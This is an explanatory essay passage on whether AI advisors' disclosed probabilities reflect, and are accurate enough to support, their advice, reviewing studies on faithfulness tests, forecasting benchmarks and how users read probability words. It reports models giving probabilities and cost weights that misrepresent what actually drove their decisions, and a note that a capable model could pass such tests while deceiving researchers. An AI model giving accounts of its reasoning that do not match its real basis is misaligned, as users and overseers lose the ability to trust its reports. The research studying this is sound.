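Finally, users have to know what it means when the assistant gives no estimate. If they know the rule and trust the assistant to follow it, they can infer from a bare "take the job" that no plausible figure would change the advice. Otherwise, they might equally conclude that the assistant never made an estimate. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that the designer announces its policy in advance, and an AI company that adopted this rule would need to do the same. It could also put a "show the estimate" button under each recommendation, so that users who wouldn't think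 to ask for an estimate know that one is available.

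## Whether the stated prediction is the one behind the advice

Suppose an AI advisor tells a user to "wait until morning", and the user presses "show the estimate" and gets "about a 1% chance of appendicitis". The number explains the advice only if the advice depended on it. Sceptics suspect that it didn't, because a language model asked for a probability may write one that is unconnected to the recommendation it already gave. Training could also teach a model to write more reassuring numbers without changing what it recommends.

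A *faithful disclosure* reports the prediction that the advice depends on, not one made up afterwards. You can't tell the two apart from a single reply, because a prediction made up afterwards can look just as reasonable. Researchers instead compare a model's stated probabilities with its choices over hundreds of cases.

### Numbers written to fit an answer

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues give a clear example of a composed explanation in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, statistics about hospital staff. Surgical wards employed 18% of the staff, of whom 8% had burnout and 13% had anxiety. Among the rest, 16% had burnout and 10% had anxiety. Sam works somewhere in the hospital, so Sam's chance of burnout is 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%, and Sam's chance of anxiety is 0.18 × 13% + 0.82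 × 10% = 10.5%.

When the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about Sam's chance of anxiety, it chose the right answer, 11%, with near certainty. They then wrote the start of a reply, ending with "I conclude that Sam is most likely to suffer from", and let the model continue. It put a 99% probability on the word "anxiety", although burnout is more likely. It then calculated both probabilities correctly, but concluded that anxiety was the more likely of the two.

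An attentive user could spot this mistake because both figures are shown. A user who saw only "anxiety, about 10.5%" would have an accurate probability that had nothing to do with why the model picked anxiety. The ten models in the study were generally much better at answering questions about probabilities than at using them when continuing a text.

The set-up is somewhat unfair, since the model had to name a diagnosis before doing any arithmetic. Assistants that reason before they reply can do the arithmetic first. But with a "show the estimate" button, the number again comes after the advice. That number may reflect how firmly the model has settled on its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, reached that conclusion about the confidence models report in their own answers.

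### Two tests of a stated probability

In February 2026, Yamin and colleagues proposed two tests that don't require access to a model's inner workings. The researcher asks the model for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another, so that neither answer can influence the other. The researcher also needs to know how each case turned out.

The *sufficiency test* checks whether the stated probability includes all the information about the outcome that went into the advice. Suppose an assistant, in separate conversations, puts the chance of appendicitis at 3% for each of 1,000 people with belly pain. It sends 200 to hospital and tells 800 to wait. If the 3% is the belief behind the advice, appendicitis should be equally common in both groups. If instead 18 of the 200 (9%) and 12 of the 800 (1.5%) have it, the advice reflects information about who has appendicitis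 that the 3% leaves out.

The 3% in this example is perfectly calibrated, because 30 of the 1,000 people have appendicitis, but it would still mislead some users. A user with a break-even probability of 2% who read "wait" and "3%" would think the advice was wrong. But only 1.5% of the people told to wait have appendicitis, so the user would be right to wait.

The researcher doesn't need to know how the model weighs a missed appendicitis against a needless trip. Any weighting sets a cutoff, so people with the same probability of appendicitis get the same advice. Some randomness in the advice is harmless as long as it is unrelated to who is ill.

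The test assumes that the weights are the same for everyone. An assistant might underestimate old people's risk but send them to hospital more readily because it treats a burst appendix as worse for them. It would fail the test even though its stated probabilities were its real ones. Yamin and colleagues count such differences in weights as part of the belief, because nobody could tell the two apart by looking only at the choices. Good personal advice should vary with the user's circumstances, so the test suits standardised cases better than real conversations.

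The *monotonicity test* checks whether a model's choices move steadily with its stated probability that the person is ill. With only two options, "go" and "wait", the share of "go" should rise as that probability rises. With a third option, such as declining to decide, choices should shift towards the options that are worth relatively more if the person is ill. Yamin and colleagues sorted each model's probabilities into five bands and checked whether any set of values for the options would produce a steady rise from band to band.

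The paper proves that a model passes both tests exactly when its choices could have come from a nearly rational decision-maker who held the stated probabilities. Passing doesn't prove that the model itself holds them. A model that halved every probability before stating it would still pass, because the halved numbers carry the same information and put the cases in the same order. The paper also acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deceiving the researcher.

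### Small gaps in the strongest models

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases in each of four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each case, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 pairs of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how much the stated probabilities left out, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict who was ill, first from the probability alone and then from the probability and the decision. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. The average reduction was 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. Every pair still failed after the researchers recalibrated the probabilities to match the observed frequencies,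 as you would expect from the appendicitis example.

The monotonicity results were better. Choices rose strictly with the stated probability in nine of the 16 pairs. In six more, they were consistent with a rise but too flat or noisy to confirm it. Only Llama's choices on the fever task clearly moved in the opposite direction.

These results count against the strong sceptical view, because numbers unconnected to the decisions would not have tracked them this well. But they also mean a user can't assume that a disclosed probability is the whole prediction behind the advice, particularly with a weaker model.

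### Bets against the stated probability

Earlier work found much larger gaps. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then told each model the market's odds and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market gives it 50% should bet that it will happen. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models in the study usually bet on the other side.

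Six of the seven models always picked the right side when the event was a fair coin toss, so most of them could work out which side to bet on. Learning from the market's odds wouldn't explain the mismatch either, because moving a prediction part of the way towards those odds would make a bet smaller without reversing it. The models also tended to pick the same side under two different instructions about how to value money, so the mismatch wasn't just noise.

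In another experiment, the models could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure of an answer. They used it only somewhat more often when their stated confidence was low. Across all the experiments, a model's calibration was only weakly related to how consistently it acted on its probabilities. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current assistants. The weak link with calibration matters more here, because it means a developer can't establish faithfulness by checking the accuracy of the stated probabilities.

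A model's stated probability can also be a better guide than its advice. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer and let models decline to answer. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when the penalty was high. They would have scored better by answering only when their stated confidence passed a simple cutoff. In such a case, disclosing the probability would be useful even though it doesn't explain the advice, because a user who knows their own break-even point could use it to overrule the advice.

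### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether any single degree of belief could account for a model's many different answers about the same case, rather than treating one stated probability as the model's belief.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, nine models answered 16 prompts. Three prompts asked about the probability, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions, and many of these were the same problem in different words. For example, the researchers asked for a decision about kidney screening in these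 three ways:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%
- accept a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise
- decide whether to screen, if missing the disease is 9 times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

By the break-even rule, all three have a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which each case has one hidden number, the degree of belief, and a higher number makes "yes" more likely in every decision. On new cases, they inferred the hidden number from the answers about probability and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. The predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order for the most capable AI models, where guessing would get 50%, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. Adding a second hidden number didn't help, so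 one seems to be enough.

Asking a model directly for a probability revealed most of this belief. For the best models, the stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all their other answers. This is the best evidence so far that a short disclosure can closely match the prediction behind the advice.

It also fits the failures that Yamin and colleagues found, because a stated probability can be a good but imprecise measurement of the belief behind the advice. If a model's underlying estimate is 1% for some patients and 5% for others, but it writes "3%" for all of them, its decisions will contain information that the number lacks. Some models do round this heavily. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) collected 960 stated probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B and found only eight different values, with 5% and 95% making up 70% of the answers. A "5%" that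 may stand for anything from 1% to 9% isn't much help to a user whose break-even probability is 2%, since the underlying estimate could be above or below that threshold.

In Smolin and Wilder's version of the sufficiency test, the decisions of capable models added less than 5% to the information the inferred belief gave about the outcome. Their version is easier to pass because they inferred the belief from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing. The two studies also measure the gap differently, so their figure isn't comparable with the 4.9% for GPT-5.

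The stated prediction can also differ from the one behind the advice because a model's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case. Asking for the advice and the probability in separate conversations therefore exaggerates the gap a user would see when both come from the same reasoning. But a model that gives both in one reply can adjust the probability to suit the advice, which the separate conversations were meant to prevent.

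### Probabilities that don't fit together

Even a probability that guides the advice may conflict with the model's other probabilities. If a model puts appendicitis at 3%, it should put "not appendicitis" at 97%. Yamin and colleagues checked a less obvious rule, that the overall chance of a disease should equal the average of the chance with a fever and the chance without one, weighted by how likely a fever is. The models often broke this rule, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't reliably follow it.

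*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses bets to measure such conflicts. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and it is possible only against a forecaster whose probabilities contradict each other. In one example, a model put the chance that a stock's return would fall in a certain range at 40.00%, the chance of the next range up at 38.33%, and the chance of the two ranges combined at 81.67%. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each separate range and sells a third of a unit on the combined range is certain to gain about 1.1% of a unit.

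This guaranteed profit is the smallest amount by which the probability furthest out of line would have to change to make the whole set consistent. Across 15 models and 14 related questions about each stock, it ranged from about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, although the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

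A gap of 0.2 points would rarely change any advice, but user remarks that should make no difference could widen it about tenfold. GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the user mentioned that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. The gap grew most when the user expressed optimism about the stock or offered an uninformed guess. People often make remarks like these when they ask for personal advice.

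The probability also depends on how the researcher obtains it. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. When the model wrote out its two probabilities, their sum differed from 100% by 12 points on average. When the researchers instead used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer, the difference was 29 points. On average, the written probabilities added up to more than 100% and the first-word probabilities to less. So such a model may not have a single probability to disclose. However, Li and colleagues ran the model with its reasoning switched off, and they cite another study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%.

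Even Jev, a commercial model built to return a probability instead of text, had a milder version of the problem. It missed by only 6 points on the same questions, but its separate probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which applied, added up to 114% on average instead of 100%.

These conflicts mostly arise between separate conversations. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that stronger models are mostly consistent within one dialogue, though their answers across conversations often conflict. An assistant could therefore give the chances of all the main outcomes together. For the engineer with the start-up offer, these would be the chances that the firm fails, survives or succeeds. The numbers would then be consistent but not necessarily informative, since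 a model could give each of the three outcomes a one-third chance whatever the question.

### The weight on each error

A recommendation depends on a probability and on how bad each mistake would be. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) estimates models' *implied costs*, which are the relative weights on different mistakes that best explain their choices, given their stated probabilities.

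The method reverses the break-even rule. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed disease and 0.3 for deferring. With a probability of disease *p*, the expected penalty is 1 − *p* for diagnosing the disease, 10*p* for ruling it out and 0.3 for deferring. The lowest expected penalty comes from ruling the disease out when *p* is below 3%, diagnosing it when *p* is above 70%, and deferring in between. A researcher who sees a model switch at 3% and 70% can work backwards to the penalties of 0.3 for deferring and 10 for a missed disease. Real choices don't switch so cleanly, so the researchers looked for the penalties that made the observed decisions most likely.

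They used the same four diagnosis tasks and four models as the February study, and also asked each model what costs it was using. The table gives the share of decisions consistent with each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reports for the task | Costs it reports for the specific case | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
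| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The inferred penalties have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. Even so, the reported penalties do badly, since a 24% match is worse than guessing at random among three options. The models often overstated how much more weight they gave to avoiding a missed disease than to avoiding a false alarm.

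Stating a probability without these weights hides half of the reasoning. Suppose an assistant tells a user, "The chance of appendicitis is about 3%, so wait until morning." This advice makes sense only if the break-even probability is above 3%, which means that the benefit of going tonight with appendicitis is less than about 32 times the burden of a needless trip. For the user who lives near the hospital, the ratio is 50, so this user should go, but the reply doesn't reveal that the assistant used a different ratio.

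An assistant could also state its threshold, as in "about 3%, and I'd send you in above 5%". The user could then compare 5% with their own figure of 2%. But the reported threshold may be as unreliable as the costs in the table, and nobody seems to have tested this.

Having the user or developer supply the weights may work better. When Yamin and colleagues told the models what costs to use, the implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but they often stopped short or overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way. More capable models seem to follow such instructions better. In Smolin and Wilder's study, GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the threshold it was given, whether the prompt expressed it as a probability, a bet or a ratio of costs. Weaker models required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent screening decision. Specifying the costs also makes mistakes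 easier to diagnose. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) specifies them with the aim of training models to decide better.

### Stating a number can change the advice

The May study also found that adding a probability to a model's prompt changes its decisions. The researchers took the probability that each model had stated in a separate conversation and included it in the prompt for the decision. The model could have estimated this probability from the case itself. Yet with it in the prompt, the models deferred less often and gave more definite diagnoses, as though deferring had become worse relative to making a mistake.

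Adding the true probability had a similar effect. If the models had simply swapped a worse probability for a better one, the researchers could have predicted how much each model's decisions would improve by correcting its probabilities and keeping its implied costs fixed. Those predictions failed, and if anything, decisions improved less where the predicted gain was larger. The predictions became fairly accurate only when the researchers also let the implied costs change.

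A rule that requires assistants to disclose their predictions may change the advice as well as explain it. When someone asks about symptoms, deferring usually means telling them to see a doctor. An assistant that has to write "about 3%" before it advises might send fewer people to a doctor and tell more of them that they are fine. That could improve an assistant that refers almost everyone, but it would be dangerous in one that already misses emergencies. The effect of a real disclosure rule could be smaller or larger than in the experiment, where the model was given the number in its prompt instead of having to write it in its reply.

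Stating the number after the advice leaves the advice unchanged, but the model may choose a number to fit it. A number stated first is more likely to be the one the advice depends on. With its own probability in the prompt, GPT-5 with high reasoning made decisions that matched a single set of implied costs in every case, compared with 74.6% of cases without it. But stating the number first may also change the advice, so a developer who adds this kind of disclosure should test the new advice as well as the number.

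## Whether the predictions are accurate enough to state

A probability can match the advice it comes with and still be wrong. A user who is told the chance of appendicitis is "about 1%" and turns out to have it can't tell whether the estimate was wrong or they were unlucky. Researchers score such estimates over many cases to find out how accurate they are.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an assistant gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so can expect an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would raise this to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for saying 50%.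 The Brier score is called a *proper scoring rule* because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without telling people anything specific to them. Suppose 30 of 1,000 people with belly pain have appendicitis. One advisor tells all of them 3%, which is the *base rate*, the frequency in the whole group. A second advisor tells 100 people 21% and the other 900 people 1%, and 21 people in the first group and 9 in the second turn out to have it. Both advisors are perfectly calibrated, but only the second distinguishes people at higher risk from those at lower risk.

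If all 1,000 live near the hospital and have a break-even probability of 2%, they would all go in based on the first advisor's prediction. With 50 units of benefit for each case of appendicitis and 1 unit of harm for each needless night, the total gain would be 30 × 50 − 970 = 530 units. Based on the second advisor's predictions, only the 100 would go in, for a gain of 21 × 50 − 79 = 971 units. The two advisors' Brier scores are still almost the same, at 0.0291 and 0.0255. An advisor who told all 1,000 that appendicitis was impossible would score 0.03. When an event is rare, the average score changes little even when the differences between predictions matter a great deal to patients.

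A more useful measure is the improvement over the base rate. The second advisor's error is 12% smaller than the first's, since 1 − 0.0255/0.0291 = 0.12. Studies of individual lives report this figure as *R²*, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average.

### Forecasts of public events

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people do. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament in which a team of the ten best AI bots competes with ten professional forecasters, or Pros. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. For each score, the last column below shows the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question if the Pros had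 given it 60%.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Bots' probability where the Pros gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The newest result is in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Neither of the 2026 gaps is large enough to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The bots on the team also had to be well chosen, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

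ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.102, which was 0.017 worse than theirs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. That is roughly the difference between a calibrated forecaster who is always 88.5% sure and one who is always 90.5% sure. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind that were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute last polled the superforecasters in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those answers.

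Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's current price. Dominus (2026) found that, as of August, none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had clearly beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will follow them even when traders overreact to news. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm, so it has an interest in the dispute. But the reliance on prices matters for personal advice, because there is no market price for questions such as whether a particular user has appendicitis.

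Matching top forecasters also doesn't show how accurate an AI system's forecasts are. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, think trained people already predict events such as elections nearly as accurately as the randomness of those events allows. If they are right, AI systems will not become much more accurate than trained people at predicting such events.

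### Five minutes or five seconds

The systems that match top forecasters do a lot of work on each question. FutureSearch's system took five minutes to produce the forecast mentioned earlier, a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It cited 212 sources and cost Alexander $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

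Ordinary chatbots are not far behind specialised forecasting systems. In July, Alexander estimated the lag at 9 to 12 months. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) had lowered the estimate to about six months and expected general models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

But even the simple bots in these comparisons do more work than a chatbot does for a quick reply. Metaculus runs dozens of its own bots, all using the same short prompt with different models. They generally search the internet, forecast five times and submit a combined answer. The best of them came 18th out of 173 in the spring. Metaculus also ran eight models at a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3.

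An assistant that answers "should I take this job?" in five seconds, without looking anything up, may give a much less accurate forecast than the same model could produce with research. Developers could have the assistant do more research when the stakes are higher. Spending $8 on a forecast makes sense for an engineer about to give up 60,000 in pay, but not for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

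Advice also needs conditional forecasts, but most tournament questions are only about whether something will happen. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think the systems have improved but still trail top superforecasters. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to study causal forecasts because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results, which they can't do with real decisions such as whether to marry.

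### How predictable is one person's life?

The best-known test of predicting individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which ran in 2017 and published its results in 2020. Researchers had interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years, and teams used the earlier interviews to predict six outcomes when the child was 15. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the 160 submitted models reached an R² of at most 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent lost a job. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes the low scores partly to the long gap between the data and the outcomes, during which families go through shocks that the earlier interviews could not record.

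*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to 484 outcomes from the same survey, since the first six might have been an unlucky selection. The researchers used data up to age 9 and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The most predictable outcomes were mostly physical, such as height (0.62), although the caregiver's marriage to the other parent (0.63) and household income (0.53) were also relatively predictable. Elaborate models improved little on a model with a single predictor, with a median gain of 0.01.

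These results don't transfer directly to an assistant, because a user can tell an assistant what happened last week. The data behind these results were six years old when the outcomes occurred, and the models were conventional ones that could not ask follow-up questions.

Research on births suggests how much that could help. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used government records on the income, education, family and housing of millions of people, while others used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

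| | Best model from government records | Best model from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who had a child whom the model identified | 64% | 66% |
| Share of people predicted to have a child who did | 55% | 91% |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes the second column look better, but the survey model also had the smaller error when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. Much of its advantage came from one question about whether people intended to have a child and when. Government records don't contain that information, but an assistant can ask the user for it.

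Better methods did not help as much. A language model that one team fine-tuned on life histories did slightly worse than a standard technique based on decision trees. No method can remove all of the error. Sivak and colleagues simulated the chance involved in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception for people whose age, partnership and intentions were fully known. On their scale, where 1 is perfect, the best possible score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, compared with 0.76 for the best real model. The simulation left out other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job, so the true maximum is probably lower.

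A forecast that is the same for everyone in a group may still be useful to someone who doesn't already know the base rate. If the engineer is sure that her start-up will succeed, she learns something from hearing that most start-ups fail, even though every other engineer would get the same forecast.

### The demand for an occupation

Career advice also depends on how many jobs there will be. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to predict an index of American job postings in 55 sectors for 2024 and 2025. They compared the models with a moving average, which predicts the mean of the last three values.

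| | Typical error of the moving average | Typical error of the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly forecasts | 23 points | 35 points |
| Yearly forecasts | 39 points | 26 points |

Over a few months, recent job postings predict future ones well, and the language models mostly added noise. The models did better on the yearly figures, where the average of the last three years was badly out of date. Their forecasts also varied with the role the prompt assigned. The typical yearly error, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared error, was about 31 points when the researchers told the models to think like an HR manager and about 40 when they told them to think like an AI specialist.

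GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1 are old and fairly weak models, so current ones may well beat the moving average at both tasks. The short horizon is a bigger problem, because the woman considering retraining as an accountant needs a forecast for at least six years and the job-postings forecasts cover two. Another part of the benchmark runs to five years, but it covers only AI-related jobs, and its dates overlap with the models' training data.

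Her forecast also depends on the progress of AI, which Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by 19 November, when Alexander was writing. One surprise doesn't refute a 5% forecast, but repeated underestimates suggest a bias, which an assistant that calls accountancy "stable" may well share.

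### Clinical probabilities

Medical questions should be easier in one respect, because the answer often comes within hours and a large hospital sees thousands of similar cases. But the available evidence on how well chatbots' confidence matches their accuracy is discouraging. In the psychiatric triage study described earlier, the chatbots expressed high confidence in nearly all their answers, so users evidently could learn very little from it. 47% of the answers were wrong, mostly on the cautious side.

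That result concerned confidence in the advice, and a model might do better when it states the chance of an illness. This is hard to check because an error that barely changes the Brier score can still reverse the advice. If an assistant states 1% when the true chance is 3%, its expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.02² = 0.0004, a small fraction of the gap that once separated AI from superforecasters. But that error reverses the advice for a user whose break-even probability is 2%.

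Small samples can't reliably show whether a low stated probability is accurate. Suppose an AI advisor gives 100 patients a 1% chance of appendicitis when their true chance is 3%. There is about a one-in-five probability that at most one of them has it, which would make the 1% look right. A developer who wants to state low probabilities therefore needs to follow up thousands of cases, and should check calibration around common decision thresholds rather than on average.

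### Whether to state a weak prediction

Advice to retrain as an accountant relies on a forecast of the demand for accountants, whether or not the assistant states it. If that forecast is unreliable, leaving it out doesn't fix the problem and makes the advice's weakness harder to see.

The forecast's uncertainty hardly matters if every plausible probability is on the same side of the break-even point. If some are on the other side, knowing how uncertain the forecast is can change the best decision. Retraining costs the woman 80,000 and earns her 400,000 over 20 years if demand for accountants lasts. If the assistant puts the chance of that at 40%, retraining now is worth 0.4 × 400,000 − 80,000 = 80,000 on average. If she waits a year, she loses a year of the extra pay and retraining is worth 0.4 × 380,000 − 80,000 = 72,000, so she should start now.

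But suppose the 40% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, 70% and 10%, and a year of watching what AI does to accountancy would show which is right. If it's 70%, retraining after the wait is worth 0.7 × 380,000 − 80,000 = 186,000. If it's 10%, she doesn't retrain and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 93,000 on average, more than starting now. The probability is 40% in both versions, so to choose well she also has to know how much that figure might change.

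The usual objection to stating a figure is that people will trust it more than they should. Alexander expects people who would dismiss a human's "11%" as falsely precise to accept the same number from an AI. If someone deciding whether to retrain hears only "40%", she may treat it as solid and retrain at once, but she would do the same if she heard only "retrain". The figure does extra harm only if it makes her surer than the advice alone would, for instance by persuading her not to ask an accountant.

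Developers could let an assistant state its own estimate only for kinds of question on which its estimates have been more accurate than the base rate in scored tests. For other questions, it would give the base rate and say so, as in "About one in ten firms like this succeeds, and I have no good evidence on whether yours is better or worse." The assistant would still have to choose which firms count as "like this". Start-ups that have already raised money probably succeed more often than start-ups in general, so it should name the group it used and let the engineer judge whether her firm belongs in it.

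## What users understand and do when they are told

Suppose an AI advisor correctly tells the engineer that "about one in ten firms like this succeeds." The figure helps her only if she notices it, understands what it refers to, trusts it about as much as she should, and makes a better decision than she would have with the advice alone. A disclosure can meet some of these conditions but not others. She might remember the figure and like the advisor for its frankness, but still take the job because the advisor recommended it.

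### Noticing

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI systems. In most of the studies, the AI's answers might be wrong. The review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only two looked at doubt. So when a warning doesn't change what people do, researchers usually can't tell whether people missed it or read it and acted the same way anyway.

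General warnings had the weakest effects in the review. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no clear difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail were more effective, helping people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

People want to know how sure an AI system is, but they rarely ask. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Most said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health (79%) or financial planning (72%), but asking for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. So many users would probably never press a "show the estimate" button, including some who would want the estimate.

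Experiments also make a prediction easier to notice than it would be in normal use. In a later experiment, Warren and colleagues made participants look at a screenshot of one question and one reply for at least 30 seconds. In a real conversation, "about a 1% chance of appendicitis" might be one sentence in a reply of several paragraphs. There seems to be no study of how many people could recall the prediction a minute later.

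### What "likely" means

If the assistant states its prediction in words, the user has to infer roughly what probability they stand for. Ballon, in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, describes a study by Mayank Kejriwal and two co-authors in *npj Complexity* that compared how people and several AI models, including GPT-4, interpret 17 phrases such as "probable" and "little chance". For 13 of the phrases, the difference was too large to be chance. People took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it at about four-fifths. People and GPT-4 agreed closely on phrases such as "almost certain".

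In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) found a closer match in 19 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model what probability it would assign to 11 expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average combines some people who take "possible" to mean a chance near zero with others who take it to mean a chance near 50%.

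The two studies used different phrases and models, but both found that models tend to attach higher probabilities to probability words than people do. The average probability across "likely" and "unlikely" was 42.5% for people and about 48% for the models. So when an assistant calls a bad outcome "unlikely", the user may think it is less likely than the assistant does.

A difference of five percentage points matters to the user who lives near the hospital, whose break-even probability is 2%, though it hardly matters to someone who only needs to know whether an outcome is more likely than not. The lowest expression that Petridis and colleagues tested, apart from "impossible", was "very unlikely". An assistant could use it for a 0.1%, a 1% or a 4% chance of appendicitis, and this user should stay at home in the first two cases and go to hospital in the third. Everyday words are too coarse for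 disclosing predictions about rare, serious outcomes, even when people and models agree on what the words mean.

Both studies measured how models interpret words, which may differ from how they choose words for a forecast. Petridis and colleagues checked for a difference by giving each model a number, asking for a matching word, and then asking in a separate conversation what number that word meant. The strongest models gave roughly the original number, but a few of the others did no better than chance.

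In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) warns that a doctor could make a bad decision if an assistant uses "unlikely" for a side effect that is much more probable than the doctor assumes. Ballon reports that Kejriwal suggests AI systems give numerical ranges alongside such words or ask users what they mean by them.

### A percentage of what?

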